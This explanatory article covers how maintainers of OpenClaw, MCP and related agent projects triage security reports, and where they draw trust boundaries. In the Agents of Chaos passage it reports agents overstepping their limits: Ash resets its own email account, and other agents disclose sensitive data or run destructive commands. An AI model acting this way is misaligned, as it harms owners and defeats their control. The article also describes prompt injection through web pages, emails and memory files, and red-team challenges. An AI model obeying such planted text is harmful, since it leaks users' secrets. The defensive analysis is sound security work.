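# How open-source maintainers triage security reports about AI agent tooling

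## What happens to a security report about an AI agent project?

Agent tooling is software that lets an AI model act on a computer as well as produce text. The term covers agent programs, the frameworks developers use to build them, the servers that provide tools to a model, and the protocols that connect these parts. Much of it is open source, so anyone can read the code and report a security flaw in it. Reports go to the project's maintainers, who have the authority to change and release the software. Many of them are volunteers. They first triage each report, which means deciding whether it is valid, in scope, new and urgent, and what to do with it.

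The usual triage procedure developed to handle programming mistakes. Agent tooling has plenty of those, but it also attracts reports in which the code ran as its developers intended and a language model followed instructions that a stranger had written.

### Three projects and their maintainers

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its user's own machine and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. By the project's own account, it can read files, run commands, install plugins and use the network. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Its code is hosted on GitHub, where it had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) by late August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The project was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and became OpenClaw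 on January 29, 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). Security records still use all three names.

Steinberger has since joined OpenAI but still makes the technical decisions. A non-profit foundation, which Red Hat joined as a founding member in July 2026, employs a small full-time staff. When OpenClaw announced the foundation, it said that companies also lend people, including a Red Hat team with a core maintainer on it, and full-time maintainers from the Chinese internet company Tencent who work on security and stability. The rest are volunteers. In a post for OpenClaw about how the project became safer, Steinberger wrote that "most" of the maintainers who triage reports "have day jobs."

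The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic released it in 2024, and people from several companies now maintain it. The work is spread across many repositories and working groups, so a report can reach the project without reaching anyone who can act on it. MCP has a Security Interest Group, open to anyone, that vets incoming threats and passes them to the group responsible. It also helps people who have filed a private report find the right maintainer.

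Cline is a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. A startup of the same name develops it in public and employs its main maintainers, although outsiders also contribute code.

### Why nobody can patch prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text can be in an email, a web page, a code comment or a plugin's manual. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarize a page that contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the reader's files to a certain address. If the model treats that text as a request and has the tools to carry it out, it may send the files.

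Databases once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a visitor's input into a database command, the database could run whatever the visitor had typed. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they receive the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the web page as one run of text, all of which affects the output. A developer can label some of the text as untrusted, and the company that makes the model can train it to ignore instructions found there. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither is a rule that a program enforces.

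The maintainers of an agent usually cannot retrain the model. OpenClaw, for example, sends its prompts to whichever model the user has chosen, such as Claude, GPT or one that runs locally. Maintainers do control the code around the model, but that code is hard to secure because, as Suwansathit and colleagues describe, the model's output in an agent is itself a control signal. When the model outputs a command, the surrounding program runs it or passes it on. An attacker who can influence the model can therefore steer the program without finding a bug in its code, and the program has no way to distinguish the resulting commands from the ones the user wanted.

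Defenses help only partly. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test on a live OpenClaw installation in which attacks on the agent's capabilities still succeeded 63.8% of the time against the strongest defense the testers tried. That figure will change with every new model, but reporters will have something to demonstrate as long as any attacks succeed.

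### From private report to public notice

Most projects ask for coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. This arrangement isn't binding, and according to GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*, it is acceptable for a reporter to go public if the maintainers don't reply or ask for too long a delay.

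CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that researchers found in OpenClaw in January 2026, illustrates what maintainers expect from a report. The flaw was in the Control UI, the web page where users manage the agent. The page took the address of the gateway, OpenClaw's central switchboard, from the link the user opened. It immediately connected to that address without checking it and sent the user's stored access token. Anyone who could get a user to click a crafted link could collect the token, use it to change the agent's safety settings, and run commands on the victim's machine, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026).

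A private report is a vulnerability report sent confidentially to the maintainers. If a repository's owner has turned on private reporting, anyone can submit one through a form on GitHub, as described in GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*. Otherwise, the reporter has to look for contact details in the project's security policy. The repository's owners, administrators and security managers decide how to handle the report. According to GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities*, they can ask the reporter for more information, open a private copy of the code to prepare a fix, accept the report as a draft advisory, or close it, if possible with an explanation.

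Before deciding what to do with a report, a maintainer normally tries to reproduce the flaw, often using a proof of concept, a demonstration that the reporter supplies. The report may go no further if nobody can reproduce the flaw, or if the behavior is real but harmless by the project's standards. To judge whether it is harmless, maintainers compare the report with the project's trust model, a written statement of which people, files and programs the project assumes are not hostile. Steinberger complains of reports that amount to "plugins execute code", or that show only that someone who already holds the access token can misuse it. CVE-2026-25253 was different because a single click gave strangers the token that was meant to keep them out.

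The maintainers also have to check whether they already know about the flaw, because several people tend to find the same mistake in a popular project. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026), an entry in the security company's database, credits two people with finding this flaw. Duplicates also appear later in the process. GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) records a second advisory for the flaw, which had the same wording as the official catalogue entry and had to be withdrawn.

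Severity determines how fast everyone moves. Maintainers usually propose a score under CVSS, a standard formula that calculates a number from 0 to 10 from a few technical facts, though the organizations that catalogue the flaw may publish their own. In this case, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, with little difficulty and without an account, but the victim had to click something. The secrecy, integrity and availability of the victim's data were all at high risk. The formula gives about 5.87 for impact and 2.84 for ease of attack, and rounds the sum up to 8.8, which counts as "high". The same flaw would score 9.8 if no click were needed. CVSS measures only technical severity, not how many people an attacker is likely to reach.

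OpenClaw fixed the flaw with a small change in version 2026.1.29, which asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. Fewer people can help write and approve such a fix than can help with any other stage. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked at the people credited in GitHub advisories. Those credited with reporting a flaw had a median of 16 followers on the site, compared with 93.5 for those credited with developing the fix. The researchers think this difference reflects the trust and access a person needs before a project will let them change security-critical code.

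Once a fix is ready, the maintainers can publish an advisory, a public notice of a confirmed vulnerability. On GitHub, its identifier starts with GHSA. They may also want a CVE number, a unique identifier from the public catalogue of recognized vulnerabilities. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one, and only within its stated scope. GitHub is a CNA and usually reviews a maintainer's request within 72 hours, according to its *Repository security advisories*. MITRE, the American non-profit that operates the catalogue, assigned the number for this flaw, as its *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows. Advisories can also be published without a CVE number. Socket reported that the security company VulnCheck once listed 170 OpenClaw advisories that had none.

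The last step is to warn users. GitHub reviews published advisories, adds them to a central database and may send automatic alerts to projects that depend on the affected software. It reviewed the OpenClaw advisory on February 2. The database also takes in entries from other sources, many of them about software that GitHub does not cover. Segal and colleagues found that in August 2025, only 23,563 of the 288,604 entries, about 8%, had been reviewed. Other organizations also pass on warnings. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, for example, explained the flaw to people on its network.

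Even for this clear-cut case, the records differ. Snyk dates the disclosure to January 30, MITRE published its entry on February 1, and the University of Toronto gives February 3. Snyk, MITRE and GitHub also each filed the flaw under a different type in CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Anyone who measures response times or counts flaws by type has to pick a source.

GitHub lists a private report as an advisory as soon as it arrives, before any maintainer has read it. The advisory's state can be triage, draft, published or closed, and only "published" means that the maintainers have confirmed a vulnerability and told the public. Of the 1,309 advisories that GitHub showed for OpenClaw at the end of April 2026, maintainers had closed 746 as invalid.

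### When the only evidence is the model's behavior

In a different hypothetical report, the reporter put hostile text on a web page and asked an agent to read the page. The agent then followed instructions in the text and did something the user had not requested. The report contains no other finding, such as a way past a login or out of a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch).

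Attacks that depend on a model's answers are harder to reproduce than those that exploit ordinary code. The crafted link behind CVE-2026-25253 exploited fixed steps in the code, which a maintainer could follow line by line. But a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the same hostile text might work only three times in ten. It might also fail with another company's model, or stop working after an update that the maintainers didn't make or know about. Two failed attempts to reproduce an attack are therefore weak evidence against the report.

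Deciding whether a prompt injection report is in scope is even harder. The user allowed the agent to read web pages and run commands, so when it does both, it may be unclear which promise the project broke. OpenClaw generally closes such reports unless they also show a boundary bypass, meaning a way past a control that the project promises to enforce. A maintainer could fairly call ninety-nine of a hundred differently worded injections duplicates, because they all share one cause, but would still have no way to fix that cause, which is the model's inability to reliably separate instructions from data.

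A severity score would depend on which tools each user has connected. An agent that can only read a calendar poses a much smaller risk than one with a company's passwords, even if the hostile text is identical. Users also have no safe version to install. GitHub advises maintainers to name a fixed version before they publish an advisory, because its automatic alerts otherwise warn people without offering an upgrade. If no fix is planned, it suggests saying so and describing how users can protect themselves. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) would have to work out whether the flaw belongs to the agent, the model or neither.

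This changes if the hostile text also gets the agent past a security control. Suppose a project promises that its agent will run only approved commands, but an attacker's text leads the model to request a forbidden one, and the checking code fails to catch it. The maintainers still can't stop such text from influencing the model, but they can fix the checking code and release a tested patch. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories by the part of the system at fault. The gateway and the connections to messaging apps accounted for 240, and the code that decides which commands may run accounted for another 77. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads. That number may be small more because of what maintainers accept as a vulnerability than because such attacks rarely succeed.

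## When does manipulating the model count as a vulnerability?

OpenClaw's maintainers already assume that hostile text can steer the model, so they want a report to show what the text achieved. The *Security Policy* in the project's repository, which sets out what to report and how, describes the model as "not a trusted principal". A principal is a person or program to which a system can grant rights. OpenClaw therefore doesn't treat a command as authorized merely because the model produced it. Under the same policy, prompt injection is a vulnerability only if it crosses a security boundary.

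The policy names five places where a boundary can exist. Authentication determines who can connect to the gateway, usually with a token or password. Tool policy determines which tools an agent may use. The sandbox confines the agent's commands, and execution approvals block a command unless it is on an approved list or the user agrees to it. The fifth is the host machine and OpenClaw's configuration files. Anyone who can edit those files counts as the operator, the person in charge of the installation.

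A valid report needs an attacker and a control that should have stopped them. OpenClaw trusts the operator, any plugin the operator has installed, and anyone authenticated to the gateway, so a report that names one of these as the attacker usually fails.

The controls also cover less than a reporter might expect. When a user approves a command, OpenClaw ties the approval to that exact command, its folder and its environment. If it can identify a single script file, it also ties the approval to that file's contents, but it doesn't try to work out everything the script might load when it runs. A report that an approved script loaded other code is therefore out of scope, whereas running a different command from the approved one would be a bypass.

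### How the wording changed

An earlier version of the rule was much blunter. On February 8, 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) had only three exclusions, one of which was "Prompt injection attacks". Read literally, this excluded even an attack that began with a hostile web page and ended with the agent outside its sandbox, although the maintainers could have fixed the sandbox. OpenClaw kept the exclusion in versions 2026.2.15 and 2026.2.22, and in the latter it also declared the agent's memory files trusted.

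For a while, OpenClaw's policy had two conflicting rules on prompt injection. The February 24 version still listed all prompt injection attacks as out of scope, but a newer list of common false positives covered only "Prompt-injection-only chains without a boundary bypass". If an injection led to a real sandbox escape, the reporter could cite the newer list to defend the report, and a maintainer could cite the older one to close it.

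OpenClaw removed the conflict in a later, undated version, which excluded "Prompt-injection-only attacks (without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass)" and added that the model is not trusted. By March 10, the project's documentation applied the same test. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) asked researchers to check before filing that the impact "crosses a documented trust boundary (not just prompt injection)".

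The test has stayed the same since then. The rule now also has its own documentation page, OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. As of September 8, 2026, that page listed injection "without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass" among the findings that maintainers close without action. OpenClaw's *Security* index page still pointed to the list on November 25.

The policy file grew from 2.3 kilobytes on February 8 to 10 kilobytes on February 24, and a later version is 14 kilobytes. Much of the new text describes types of reports that maintainers often receive and usually close. Writing for OpenClaw, Steinberger wrote that the project needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and that the file gives maintainers something concrete to cite when they close a bad report.

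### Four reports under the rule

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* warns that when a user asks an agent to research a subject and write a social media post about it, hidden instructions in a search result could make the agent read secrets and publish them in the post. If the user had given the agent tools for searching, reading files and posting, OpenClaw would close a report of this attack, because no control was supposed to block any of those steps. The report would count as a vulnerability if the operator had barred the agent from reading files and the hidden instructions got it to read one anyway, because the code that enforces the tool policy would have failed.

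The same reasoning covers people who talk to the agent directly. OpenClaw's documentation warns operators that if everyone in a company's Slack workspace can message an agent, any of them can get it to use its tools. A colleague who does this crosses a boundary only if the tool is reserved for the agent's owner.

Reports about poisoned memory are harder to judge. OpenClaw keeps an agent's long-term notes in plain text files on the user's machine, which the agent can search later. The policy rules out reports in which an attacker writes malicious content into a memory file and the memory search then returns it. The maintainers reason that anyone who can edit those files already has the operator's access. That reasoning is convincing if the attacker broke into the machine, but less so if the attacker only sent an email and the agent itself copied the hostile text into its notes.

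Another user might report that the agent ran a command directly on their computer when they expected it to run in a sandbox. The sandbox is off by default, and the policy excludes reports whose only claim is that commands reach the host while the sandbox is off or unavailable. The settings make this misunderstanding easy. According to the policy, the setting for where commands run defaults to "sandbox", but this is only a preference, and commands run on the host if no sandbox is active. OpenClaw's security audit, a command that checks an installation for risky settings, warns about this combination. If the sandbox is on, a command that escapes it would make a valid report, unless the operator had explicitly allowed that tool to run outside it.

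The maintainers accepted a report about protected settings, published as GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr. OpenClaw gives agents a tool that can change the gateway's configuration. Because a manipulated model could abuse this tool, the developers had added a guard that checked each change against a handwritten denylist, a list of settings that the model must not touch. A denylist permits changes to any setting that isn't on it, and the developers did not keep theirs up to date as OpenClaw gained settings.

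According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a manipulated model could change settings that affected how commands run, how network connections are secured, where credentials go and what the operator's policies allow. The changes could survive a restart and weaken other boundaries, so one successful injection might have made the next more damaging.

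The maintainers rated the flaw "high" because the guard was "the explicit model-to-operator boundary" for lasting changes to the configuration. They might have closed the report because only the owner could use the vulnerable tool and OpenClaw trusts owners, but the model is not the owner, even when it acts on the owner's behalf. The technical facts in the advisory give a CVSS score of 8.8, the same as for the crafted link in CVE-2026-25253. This attack requires some existing access but doesn't require the user to click anything.

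Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The model can now change only a few named settings, and the guard rejects changes to any others, including settings that developers add later and forget to classify. Hostile text may still lead the model to request a forbidden change, but the request will fail. A maintainer can test this by sending the request directly, without running a model.

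### Why maintainers prefer to judge boundaries

Maintainers can repair a fault in a control and add a test that catches it if it returns. An audit of OpenClaw by the security firm Trail of Bits found many such faults. *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), from ClawBeat, a news site that follows the project, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 of medium and six of low. Some arose because permissions were lost between the steps of an agent's request. In others, the program checked one resource and then acted on a different one. The project fixed all the issues that required action, and users could install the fixes.

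Faults of this kind also follow patterns that a program can search for. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 446 OpenClaw advisories that described flaws in source code. The researchers wrote search rules based on the 229 earlier advisories and tested them on the 217 later ones. With the new rules, one scanner found 66.8% of the later flaws, up from 21.7% with its standard rules, and a second found 75.1%, up from 13.8%. The rules also raised many false alarms on current code, so someone still has to review the results. The researchers left out failures that depend on the model's judgment, because reading the agent's source code doesn't reveal them.

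The software is much harder to judge from tests of the model's behavior. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make the author's OpenClaw assistant reveal a file of secrets by emailing it. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and had a few lines of written rules against obeying emails. Irarrázaval suspects a weaker model would have done worse. He also found that a few obvious attacks in a batch of emails made the agent more likely to treat the rest as attacks, so he changed the setup to process each email separately.

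*AutoRedClaw* (2026), by contrast, reports that attacks using OpenClaw's instruction and memory files succeeded more than 60% of the time on average. Both results are about OpenClaw, but they differ in the model, the instructions and how the hostile text arrived. If a maintainer accepted "the agent can be fooled" as a vulnerability, the advisory might be correct for one user and wrong for another running the same version. A maintainer who asks whether a control failed doesn't have to settle whether the agent can be fooled.

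### What the rule leaves out

A boundary test requires a boundary to cross, and a default installation has few between the model and the machine. In its September 2026 documentation, OpenClaw says that commands run on the host without approval prompts by default, and that this is an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. The sandbox is also off by default. If a hostile email gets such an agent to delete the user's files, it may not cross any boundary. The same email would produce a valid report on a stricter installation if it got past the sandbox or an approval prompt. A project with weaker default protections therefore has to accept fewer reports.

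For example, an agent with unrestricted access to the host's command line could presumably bypass the configuration guard by editing the configuration file with an ordinary command instead of the guarded tool. Changing the file through that tool was rated a high-severity vulnerability, but the same change from the command line would be documented behavior. The guard is still worth having because some operators let an agent use the tool but restrict its commands. But the severity rating is little indication of how much safer the fix made a user who had left the command line open.

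OpenClaw calls its defaults conservative, with some justification. The gateway normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and groups have to be on an approved list. These defaults restrict who can talk to the agent, but they do much less to protect against a web page or email that the user asks it to read, because whoever wrote it never has to get past the pairing code. For that case, the documentation advises operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. OpenClaw describes the sandbox, which the operator has to switch on, as "not a perfect security boundary" but one that materially limits access to files and processes.

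The policy's treatment of memory files has a different weakness. It excludes reports that "require write access" to trusted files, as if only a trusted person could put text there. Yet an OpenClaw agent can edit its own memory and operating instructions, and it does so partly in response to what it reads. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026) describes how text from attacks that the model had blocked could still end up in the agent's notes, where it later counted as trusted context even though the attacker never had write access.

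The policy handles some other trusted files more carefully. For example, it excludes reports that rely on a planted file link unless the reporter shows an untrusted way for an attacker to have created the link. The exclusion for memory files has no such exception. One reason may be that planting a link depends on code, whereas getting something into memory depends partly on what the model writes down, so the maintainers would again have to judge the model's behavior.

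However, some of that route is ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues say the code that writes to an agent's memory should check whether text is safe to store among trusted instructions, and they count a missing check as a software weakness. A maintainer could act on such a finding without retraining a model, for instance by having the code record which notes came from outside.

OpenClaw has published advisories for borderline cases. GitLab lists one whose stated impact is that prompt injection "may alter agent behavior", possibly leading to unintended tool use or disclosure of sensitive information. Maintainers can fix a flaw in how the program passes text to the model, even though the harm depends on what the model does next.

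A user whose agent has emailed their passwords to a stranger suffers the same harm whether or not the attack crossed a boundary, but the classification affects what users hear about such attacks. If the maintainers close the report, no advisory reaches the people who run the same setup, and they have to learn about the risk from the documentation. Maintainers have a good reason not to issue an advisory for each new wording of an injection, since there is no fixed version to install. That reason is weaker where a safer default would have prevented the harm.

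The project also writes the rules by which it judges reports. It can add an exclusion after a kind of report becomes common, as it did several times in February 2026. Some terms are open to interpretation. For instance, the policy lists execution approvals among the sources of security boundaries but elsewhere describes them as guardrails against accidental commands. These descriptions can both be true, because an approval prompt can limit what the model does without protecting one user from another, but a reporter can't be sure which one a maintainer will apply.

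The rules are at least public, so a reporter can check a decision against them. The advisory about the configuration guard also counts in the project's favor, because the maintainers applied their rule about the model against their own code when they could have closed the report on the grounds that only the owner could use the tool.

### Fixes without an advisory

Maintainers may still change the code after closing a report. The policy distinguishes vulnerabilities from hardening, which means changes that make an attack harder or less damaging even though no promised control has failed. In one of the policy's examples, a check meant to detect disguised commands works in one part of OpenClaw but not in another. If the reporter shows no way past a real boundary, maintainers may close the report or track it as low-priority hardening. They may also fix settings that let a trusted operator crash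 the program by mistake.

Steinberger cites this work in his defense of the project. He writes that most of the hardening addresses threats between users, which most people who run OpenClaw never face, and that some of it took features away from ordinary users. "We did it anyway," he adds, because companies now run the software in production. This rebuts the charge that maintainers use the rule to avoid work, but it doesn't fully address the complaint about notice, since a user who updates only when an advisory appears may keep running the older code.

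### One trusted user, and the dispute over "Agents of Chaos"

The maintainers' broadest defense is that OpenClaw is a personal assistant. They designed it for one trusted person, who may run several agents, and they don't promise to protect users from each other when they share an agent. A company that wants that protection should run separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines or user accounts.

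*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of agents in the shared setting that this design excludes. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an owner and a virtual machine. The agents had email accounts and places on a Discord chat server, where people other than their owners could also give them instructions. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download.

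In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret, and then pressed it to delete the related email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved a more drastic solution, Ash reset its email account on the machine and lost access to its mail. In other cases, agents disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive commands. The researchers counted at least ten significant security breaches.

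In his post for OpenClaw, Steinberger objected that the researchers had run OpenClaw with administrator rights, broad command-line access, guardrails disabled and no sandboxing, and had then presented these results as if a new installation came that way. He said that the paper later added a short acknowledgment that the guardrails were off, but that the headlines about it did not change.

Shapira and colleagues now concede much of this. They write that, unlike the default settings, their setup gave the agents unrestricted command-line access, sometimes with administrator rights, and no limits on tool use. They add that this "homebrewed" system did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The results are therefore poor evidence of what happens to a single user who runs OpenClaw as recommended.

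Steinberger's complaint about sandboxing is weaker. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so these agents ran without it, as they would in an ordinary installation. The researchers had also put each agent on an isolated virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, which is more separation than a user gets by installing OpenClaw on a laptop. They wanted to show that serious failures can happen when several people interact with an agent, not to estimate how often agents fail, so one clear case is enough.

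OpenClaw's maintainers would probably close a report about Ash's lost mail. In their trust model, anyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, and Steinberger describes this as "the design, not a hidden auth bug". The researchers could accept that decision and still defend their study, because they were studying what happens when people use agents this way, while the maintainers were asking whether the code did what the project promised. People do use agents in group chats, which OpenClaw supports.

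The project has also widened its idea of a trusted user. In March 2026, its documentation described a single-user assistant, although it accepted a company agent shared by people who trust each other. A later OpenClaw text defines the basic unit as "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other" and lists group chats among the supported uses. This suits companies, but the project treats requests from everyone the operator adds to the trusted group as legitimate. If a colleague turns hostile, or an attacker takes over the colleague's chat account, they can use the agent's tools until someone removes their access.

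The one-user design answers only some objections to the rule. It explains why OpenClaw makes no promise about strangers who share an agent, but it has no bearing on someone who uses an agent alone and asks it to summarize a hostile web page. That person has followed the recommendation about sharing, and the attacker's text still reaches the model. Their protection depends on the sandbox, the tool policy and the approvals they have turned on.

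### When someone else sets the boundaries

The boundary test depends on someone having decided what the agent may do. Zhang and colleagues contrast ready-made agents such as OpenClaw with frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building applications. A programmer who uses a framework decides what privileges the application will have. OpenClaw is a complete program that comes with its tools and its connections to the computer already in place, and it runs with the full rights of the user who starts it.

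The same attack can therefore lead to different decisions. Suppose hostile text makes an application built on a framework send a customer's records to a stranger. If the application's programmer gave the model access to all the records and a tool for sending email, the mistake may lie in the application, and the framework's maintainers can't fix it. They can fix faults in their own code, such as a parser that runs the model's output as a program instead of only reading it. OpenClaw's maintainers have no application programmer to refer the reporter to. They decide what the program allows by default, and any further restrictions are up to the person who installed it, who may know nothing about security. MCP's maintainers have to decide what counts as a vulnerability in a protocol that other people implement.

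## Who is responsible when the risky behaviour is part of the design?

MCP's maintainers faced this question over how the protocol starts tools on a user's own computer. In MCP, an AI application such as a code editor is the client, and the program that provides a tool is the server. The two can communicate over a network or over STDIO (standard input and output), the text channels that an operating system gives each program it starts. STDIO is meant for servers on the same machine as the client.

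With STDIO, the client starts the server itself. A configuration entry contains a command and its arguments, such as "python" and the name of a script. The application passes this entry to an SDK (software development kit), a library that handles the protocol. The SDK runs the command with the application's permissions and then exchanges opening messages with the new program. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) explains that if the program isn't an MCP server, the exchange fails and the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who controls the configuration can therefore run commands on the machine with the application's permissions.

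On a laptop, the person who sets the command for an MCP server is normally the owner, who could type the same command into a terminal. But some developers built web applications that let other people add MCP servers through a form, and the commands then ran on the application's server.

### What OX Security found

OX Security, which sells software security products, began investigating this behavior in November 2025, contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, and published its findings on April 15. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the behavior a "critical, systemic vulnerability" and blames a design decision in the official SDKs, which cover ten programming languages. On this view, every developer who builds on an SDK inherits the problem.

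OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, a product-by-product list, sorts the affected software into four groups. The first is web applications that ran any command a user entered. The second is web applications with a filter that the researchers bypassed. The third is coding tools in which hostile text could lead the model to edit the tool's own MCP configuration. In the fourth, the web page offered only network connections, but the server still accepted STDIO entries if someone altered the request.

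The researchers also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. This is a separate problem from the STDIO design, because a person who installs a malicious server has chosen to run its code, regardless of how the SDK starts it.

OX's best-known figures mix counts and estimates. The company counted more than 30 disclosures to projects, at least ten CVE numbers and six live platforms on which it ran commands. It also found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The figure of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an extrapolation from those public servers, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, although the same article ends by saying OX "documented" 200,000 servers.

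The 150 million figure counts downloads. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes his own secure gateway for agents, gives 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, so they are probably the source of the total. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice, and automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. Download counts also don't measure how many installations let a stranger reach the configuration.

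OX has a commercial interest in the flaw looking serious. The post that announced the flaw also advertises new features in OX's products that detect it. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite describes how his team used OX's work to audit their own MCP server. He considers the advisory well reported but thinks its headline makes the technical finding sound broader than the text supports.

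### The table of CVE numbers

A table in OX's main post marks three of ten products, LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT, as patched. It lists GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz and Windsurf as "reported", which means only that OX told the developers, not that they agreed or are working on a fix. Upsonic is marked "warning" because its developers added a warning for users but didn't change the behavior.

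The table gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz. OX's advisory lists Jaaz under CVE-2026-30616, so the table's entry for Jaaz looks like a copying error, and the ten products have ten different numbers. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) also links the number to Bisheng, but only as a "candidate". In June, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026) still listed no severity rating for the CVE and described it with a passage from news coverage. OX's advisory also includes numbers for Flowise and LangBot, which bring the total to 12. LangFlow and Letta have none, even though OX ran commands on Letta's production servers.

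The official record for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, confirms the number in OX's table but differs from it on how easy the attack is. In that record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a score of 9.8, which assumes that the attacker needs no account. OX's table describes the attacker as authenticated, and LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), write in *Security Update* that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. If an ordinary account is required, the same formula gives 8.8.

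MITRE published that record on July 15, three months after OX's announcement. By then, part of the same problem already had a second CVE number. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) shows that GitHub assigned the number and published it on May 8. It covers two functions that let a user test an MCP server before saving it, which LiteLLM closed in the same fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) scores it 8.7 under a newer version of CVSS and does assume that the attacker has an account.

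The split matters to anyone deciding how urgently to upgrade. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* reports that attackers are exploiting CVE-2026-42271. CISA's entry for the number in OX's table, dated July 16, lists no exploitation, so a user who looked up only that number could miss the attacks.

### How the projects replied

Anthropic told OX that this is how STDIO servers work and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX made that reply public. VentureBeat notes that the only word Anthropic itself put on the record was "expected", and that the company didn't respond to a request for comment. Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic changed its security guidance to recommend caution with STDIO adapters. The researchers said this "didn't fix anything". OX addressed its demands to Anthropic throughout, although Anthropic had donated MCP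 to the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

Several downstream projects took the same position as Anthropic. In the table below, LangChain's entry refers to its MCP adapter. FastMCP is a library for building MCP software, Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent, and Cursor is a commercial code editor.

| Project | Reply | Where the reply appears |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Application authors must check input from untrusted sources | OX's paper, quoted by flyingpenguin |
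| FastMCP | Not a vulnerability, because the MCP specification has STDIO start a subprocess | OX's paper, quoted by flyingpenguin |
| Gemini CLI | Known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon | OX's paper, quoted by flyingpenguin |
| Cursor | By design, because the user must accept the change to the configuration file | OX's paper, quoted by flyingpenguin |
| LiteLLM | Accepted and fixed, with the qualification that an attacker needed an account | Dholakia and Jaffer |

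The entries for Gemini CLI and Cursor are so terse that they may be OX's summaries and not the companies' own words.

The flyingpenguin post treats the near-identical answers as a sign that nobody thought hard about the threat. But LangChain's adapter and FastMCP both pass commands to the official SDK's launch function, so similar answers are likely whether or not the design is sound. According to OX's advisory, some vendors also argued that the command runs inside a sandbox and can't reach other users' data. OX accepts this but adds that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the origin of other traffic.

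### Why the same behavior is a flaw in an application

The SDK receives a command as text and can't distinguish what the machine's owner wrote in a file from what a stranger typed into a web form. The application's developers do know the source, because they built the form and decided who may use it. If the form lets someone run programs on the server without the right to do so, the application has failed to enforce a limit, which is the kind of boundary bypass that OpenClaw's rule also requires. Archestra, another vendor, makes a similar point in *MCP STDIO Command Injection*: STDIO assumes one trusted caller, and the transport can't detect when several users start to share a server.

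LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, lets users add an STDIO server from its settings page. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that LangFlow gave a session token to anyone who asked for one, so a visitor could run commands without logging in. LangFlow's developers designed it for local use, but OX found 915 copies reachable over the internet. The people who exposed those copies share the blame, but only LangFlow's maintainers could stop it from giving tokens to anyone who asked.

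OX says it reported this on January 11 and that LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledged it directly on March 18, 66 days later. The reported delay is in some tension with OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, which advises buyers to prefer software with commercial backing.

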